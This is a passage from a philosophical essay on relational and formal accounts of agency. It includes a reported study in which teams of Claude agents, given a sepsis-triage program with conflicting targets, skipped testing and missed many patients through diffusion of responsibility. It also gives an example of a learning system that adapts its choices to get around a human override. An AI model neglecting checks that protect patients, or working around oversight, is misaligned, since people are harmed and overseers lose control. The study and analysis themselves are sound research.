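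Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist philosopher, goes further in *Posthumanist Performativity* (2003). Barad starts from Niels Bohr's interpretation of quantum physics, in which "position" has a meaning only when there is an apparatus with fixed parts, such as a ruler nailed to a table. "Momentum" requires an apparatus with moving parts, so no single arrangement gives both terms a definite meaning. A measurement therefore describes the object and the apparatus together, rather than a property the object already had.

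Barad extends this beyond the laboratory. In Barad's account, a particular arrangement makes a cut that separates a subject from an object, and the separation holds only within that arrangement. Things do not have boundaries before they interact. Barad concludes that "agency is not an attribute but the ongoing reconfigurings of the world".

Relational theorists disagree about whether agency is a property of individual entities. The sociologist Andrew Pickering treats it as one, and includes weather systems and scallops among the entities that have it. Barad criticises this view, arguing that adding more things to the list of agents still makes the mistake of treating agency as something each of them has individually.

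Formal and relational accounts both object that models of a single goal-seeking agent take for granted a boundary that somebody had to draw. Suchman objects to treating an individual thinker as the starting point of rational action, and adds that doing so hides other people's work. Drawing on the scholar Alexandra Chasin, she points out that a "smart" labour-saving machine makes it easy to forget the bank staff, programmers and chip workers who keep it running.

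Four claims are easy to run together here:

- **Description.** Whether something is an agent depends on how one describes it.
- **Outside conditions.** A system's agency depends on things outside it.
- **Many parts.** Agency belongs to many parts acting together and not to any one of them.
- **Practice.** Social practices produce agents by drawing the boundaries between them and everything else.

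### Agency and description

The formal results support the claim about description for many systems but not all, because a device that always acts the same way has zero plasticity in every set of environments. The clearest support comes from Kenton and colleagues' thermometer graphs, where the thermometer is a decision, a utility or neither, depending on which other variables the modeller includes.

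Kenton and colleagues say that these graphs do not contradict one another, because the thermometer's mechanism variable means something different in each. It stands for how the thermometer depends on the blueprint if the graph includes the blueprint, and for how likely each kind of thermometer is if the graph leaves the blueprint out.

Barad gives a similar answer to a puzzle about light. Light that passes through two slits forms a wave pattern, but the pattern disappears if physicists change the apparatus to detect which slit each particle went through. Following Bohr, Barad sees no conflict, because each result belongs to a different arrangement of the apparatus.

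The parallel between causal frames and Bohr's apparatuses holds only in part. No apparatus gives both results about light at once, whereas anyone who has the graph with all three variables can derive the smaller graphs. In this respect, causal frames are more like maps at different scales.

The claim about description also differs from Barad's position. Barad rejects representationalism, the belief that descriptions and the world they describe are distinct kinds of things. The formal work relies on that distinction, because its frames are different ways of describing a system that is already there. Someone can accept every result about frames and still believe in separate, independent objects.

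### Agency and the outside world

There is also good support for the claim that agency depends on conditions outside the system. A thermostat passes the causal test only when it is considered together with its designers. A mouse's MEG for getting cheese is zero if nothing it does affects whether it gets any. Kenton and colleagues remark that a person may be almost perfectly agentic in one context and as easy to manipulate as a tool in another.

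Rajcic and Søgaard suggest that goals need not be intrinsic to agents. They cite research by El-Gaby and colleagues in which the brains of mice encoded progress through a task rather than the goal itself. If that is right, searching a system for a stored goal may be a mistake. But the cells that track progress are inside the mouse, so the finding is weak evidence that the source of the mouse's behaviour lies outside it.

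A property can also depend on something external without existing only in relation to it. An astronaut's weight depends on the nearest planet or moon, and on the Moon it is about a sixth of what it is on Earth. But the astronaut's mass is the same in both places and helps explain both weights. The relational view requires that agency have no similar basis in the agent itself.

The example of the mouse on ice and the clockwork toy counts against relational accounts. When the cheese moves, the mouse changes sides and the toy doesn't. Everything outside them is the same, so the difference must lie in the mouse and the toy. Evolution and past experience gave the mouse this ability, as a relational theorist could point out, but the mouse now carries it from one floor to the next.

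### Teams that act less safely than a single agent

There is partial agreement that agency belongs to many parts together. Chai and Railton hold that an organised group of agents can itself be capable of agency. Kenton and colleagues note that advanced reinforcement learning systems can combine parts that are not agents into a whole that pursues goals.

Teams of language models provide a more direct test. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, gave the same task to a single AI agent and to a team of nine running on the same model. One agent on the team managed the project and divided the work among the other eight, who were coders. All nine shared a set of files, but the coders could not message one another.

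The task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set targets of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average.

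No program can meet both targets. Catching 27 of the 28 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while the budget covers treatment for only 14 patients, so any program that stays within it misses at least half the cases. The researchers built in this conflict to see which target the agents would favour.

The team's programs caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7, 35 with Opus 4.6, about 5 with Opus 4.1 and about 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

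A second task, building a news recommender, involved a conflict between increasing readership and avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Testing a model alone, or testing a team of copies on a different task, therefore doesn't show how the team will behave on a given task.

To explain the gap, the researchers had another model read the transcripts of the sepsis runs. It recorded whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that patients would be harmed, and tried to fix the problem. Teams of Mythos Preview agents did all three less often than single agents. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies.

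A team of nine should find such problems more often than a lone agent, since any member could check. If a lone agent checks 80% of the time, and nine agents each checked as often and independently, only about one run in two million would go unchecked. The lower rate in teams means that an agent's place in the team changed what it did.

The researchers then estimated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the basic team these three behaviours could explain. The figures are percentage points of sepsis cases caught, across the models.

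| Arrangement | Advantage over the basic team | Advantage left after allowing for testing, noticing and fixing |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with one coder as safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document from the manager | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage but almost none of the document's effect. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document instead made the coders more cautious in their own parts of the program. Combining the lead and the document was the most reliable remedy.

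There are reasons for caution. The model that read the transcripts had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its judgements, although it had to support them with quotations. On the recommender task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model. All the models are from Anthropic's Claude family.

The study still gives relational accounts important support, because the agents in the two conditions ran on the same model but behaved differently depending on how the researchers had organised them. No description of one agent working alone would have predicted the result. But the explanation depends on what individual agents did or failed to do, and the most effective single change was to give one of them responsibility for the whole. This fits the view that agency exists at more than one level better than the view that no individual has it.

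A relational theorist could reply that the "single" agent is also an arrangement, made up of a model, tools, instructions and the people who wrote them. That is true and a good reason to say which parts a test includes, but it doesn't show that the smaller arrangement has no agency of its own.

Srinivasan and colleagues also didn't test whether the team itself was an agent. An experimenter could do so by telling the manager before work began that treatment had become much cheaper, and seeing whether the finished program treated more patients. The experimenter would then repeat the test after telling the manager that nobody would ever use the program. If the price of treatment no longer made a difference, the team would be responding to the effects of its work, as the causal definition requires.

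### Agency and practice

The formal results can neither confirm nor refute Barad's version of the claim about practice, because a causal graph can't represent it. Barad holds that relations come first and that separate things emerge from them. In a causal graph, by contrast, a modeller needs the variables before drawing any arrows between them.

Bacteria were building their own membranes long before people existed, so boundaries do not come only from human practices. This need not refute the claim, because Barad explicitly denies that the practices in question are human ones and could treat the growth of a membrane as another example.

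A more modest version of the claim is that people's practices shape which systems can act and what they do. Experiments can test this version, and the one with the safety lead is evidence for it. When the researchers changed the lead's instructions and role, patients in the simulation who would have gone untreated got treatment.

Modellers could study Suchman's example of anaesthesia in the same way. A patient who is awake and needs more oxygen breathes faster. When the patient is deeply anaesthetised and on a ventilator, the staff have to notice the need and adjust the machine. A graph for each stage of the operation would show what regulates the patient's breathing at that stage. This would make part of the relational account precise, but would leave open whether patient and machine were separate things to begin with.

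### Does "relative" mean "not real"?

Kagan and colleagues object that frame-dependence would stop agency from being an objective feature of a system. This doesn't follow in general. The train passenger's speed depends on the frame, but anyone who knows how fast the train is moving can convert between the carriage's frame and the track's. Observers in the carriage and beside the track also agree on some quantities, such as how quickly two passengers are approaching each other.

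The comparison therefore suggests two things to look for in agency, which are rules for converting between frames and quantities that all frames share.

Some conversion rules do exist. Take the mouse that can see the cheese but slips to the opposite side with probability s. If it ends up at the cheese with probability f, the probability that it chose the correct side is

(f − s) / (1 − 2s).

If s is 0.2 and f is 0.8, the mouse must be choosing correctly every time. If s is still 0.2 but f is 0.68, the mouse is choosing correctly 80% of the time. Its MEG is then 0.07 for its position and 0.19 for its choice. The chance of slipping plays the same role as the speed of the train. The rule fails when s is 0.5, because the mouse's position then gives no information about its choice.

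The Bayesian method of Orseau and colleagues also has a conversion rule. In the example of eight moves to a balloon, the odds that the system is an agent are about 9.7 to 1 with four candidate goals. An observer who adds 96 goals that contribute almost nothing multiplies those odds by 4/100, which gives about 0.39 to 1, or a probability of 0.28.

Conversion is impossible between other frames, such as MEG and the causal test, which measure different things. The clockwork toy and the mouse that learns can have the same MEG, but only the mouse passes the causal test, so no formula can derive the causal test's result from the MEG score.

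Jiang showed that the expected return of a fixed policy is one quantity that doesn't depend on the boundary. But the mouse on ice and the clockwork toy both have an expected return of 0.70, so expected return can't be agency.

A better candidate is how a system responds to interventions. Modellers who disagree about whether to call a mouse's position a decision or a utility can still agree that the mouse goes left when the cheese moves left, as long as their frames include the mouse's direction and the cheese's location. These responses are facts about the system and its surroundings, and the different verdicts about agency are ways of summarising them.

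Agency may be more like a constellation than like velocity. The stars of the Plough form that shape only when seen from our part of the galaxy, and an astronomer can calculate how they would look from elsewhere, but no calculation can show that they form a plough rather than part of a bear. Likewise, experiments can establish how a system responds, but people also have to decide which responses are worth grouping under the word "agent", though they can do so sensibly.

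Abel and colleagues call the choices in a frame "arbitrary", which may mean that nothing in the system forces one choice, or that there is no reason to prefer one over another. The formal results give some support to the first reading, but the second doesn't follow from it. For example, nothing about a city determines the scale of a map, but a walker has good reason to avoid a map that shows only motorways.

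### Choosing a frame by its predictions

Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might guide the choice of frame. They also compare frames with the three levels at which the neuroscientist David Marr explained vision: the hardware, the procedure it carries out, and the problem the procedure solves. On this view, a frame can be right for one question and unhelpful for another.

Dennett made the idea of predictive power more precise in *Real Patterns* (1991). He proposed that a pattern in data is real if some description of the data is more compact than a complete list, whether or not anyone has found that description. A complete list of 100 choices between left and right takes 100 bits. If a mouse went to the cheese in 90 of those rounds, someone who knows where the cheese was needs to record only the exceptions, which takes about 47 bits. This saving is a fact about the mouse's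 behaviour rather than the observer's attitude.

Dennett also accepted that two observers can find different patterns in the same data, each with its own exceptions, and do equally well. Suppose a second observer notices that the mouse went to the warmer side in 90 rounds, and that the exceptions to the two rules never coincide. Each rule alone reduces the record to 47 bits. In Dennett's view, there may be no deeper fact about which rule describes what the mouse really wants.

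In this case, though, an observer can do better by using both rules. The rules make the same prediction in 80 rounds and are right in all of them, so only the other 20 rounds need recording, at one bit each. This saves another 27 bits, so the combined description is shorter if the second rule takes fewer than 27 bits to state. Over 1,000 rounds the saving would be about 270 bits, and the combined description would almost certainly be shorter.

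Comparing predictive power can therefore settle some disputes that look like ties, but the result depends on how much data there is and what one wants to predict. For a hospital choosing an AI system to write its sepsis program, a frame that covers the whole team predicts better than one that covers a single agent. The smaller frame is probably better for a developer who wants to know why one coder's part of the program crashes. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that several interpretations of a system can be equally valid if each predicts well in its own context. For a given question, however, one interpretation can still predict better than another.

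### Responsibility and risk

Relational theorists can reasonably reply that prediction is only one use of frames, and that frames also influence who gets blamed. For Barad, drawing a boundary always excludes something, and whoever draws it has to answer for the exclusion. Suchman adds that accountability involves more than finding an author, because it requires understanding what an arrangement does and who gains or loses by it.

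If a hospital used one of the team's programs from the sepsis task and patients died, an investigator could look at the coder who never tested it, the manager who divided the work, or the company that organised the team. All of these frames leave out whoever set the spending limit of $1,000 per patient, which could not be met without missing at least 14 cases. A model of the AI team could predict the deaths very accurately without including that decision.

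In the same study, Srinivasan and colleagues told every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole system. This didn't reliably close the gap, whereas making one coder the safety lead worked well on three of the five models. An account on which everyone in a network shares agency may be accurate, but people still have to decide whose job it is to check.

Modellers can reply that many arguments about risk require a prediction of how a system will respond when someone intervenes, not an answer to what agency ultimately is. Kenton and colleagues analyse a system whose decisions a person can override. In its mechanised graph, an arrow runs from the override mechanism to the system's decision rule, because a system that ignored that mechanism would usually do worse.

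Suppose a handler on a dry floor reverses the mouse's choice three times in four, and the cheese is on the right nine times in ten. A mouse that learns about the handler will choose left so that it is sent right, and will still reach the cheese 70% of the time. The clockwork toy will keep turning right, and its success rate will fall from 90% to 30%. An overseer needs to know which kind of system they have, because only a system like the mouse will find a way around the oversight, whether or not anyone calls it an agent.

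This reply is enough for many questions about safety, but it covers only the interventions that someone thought of testing. Srinivasan and colleagues varied the team's roles, reviews, messages and documents, and kept the budget fixed. A hospital can learn from their results what a safety lead would probably achieve, but not what a larger budget would. A modeller could easily add the budget as a variable once somebody had argued that it should be open to change.
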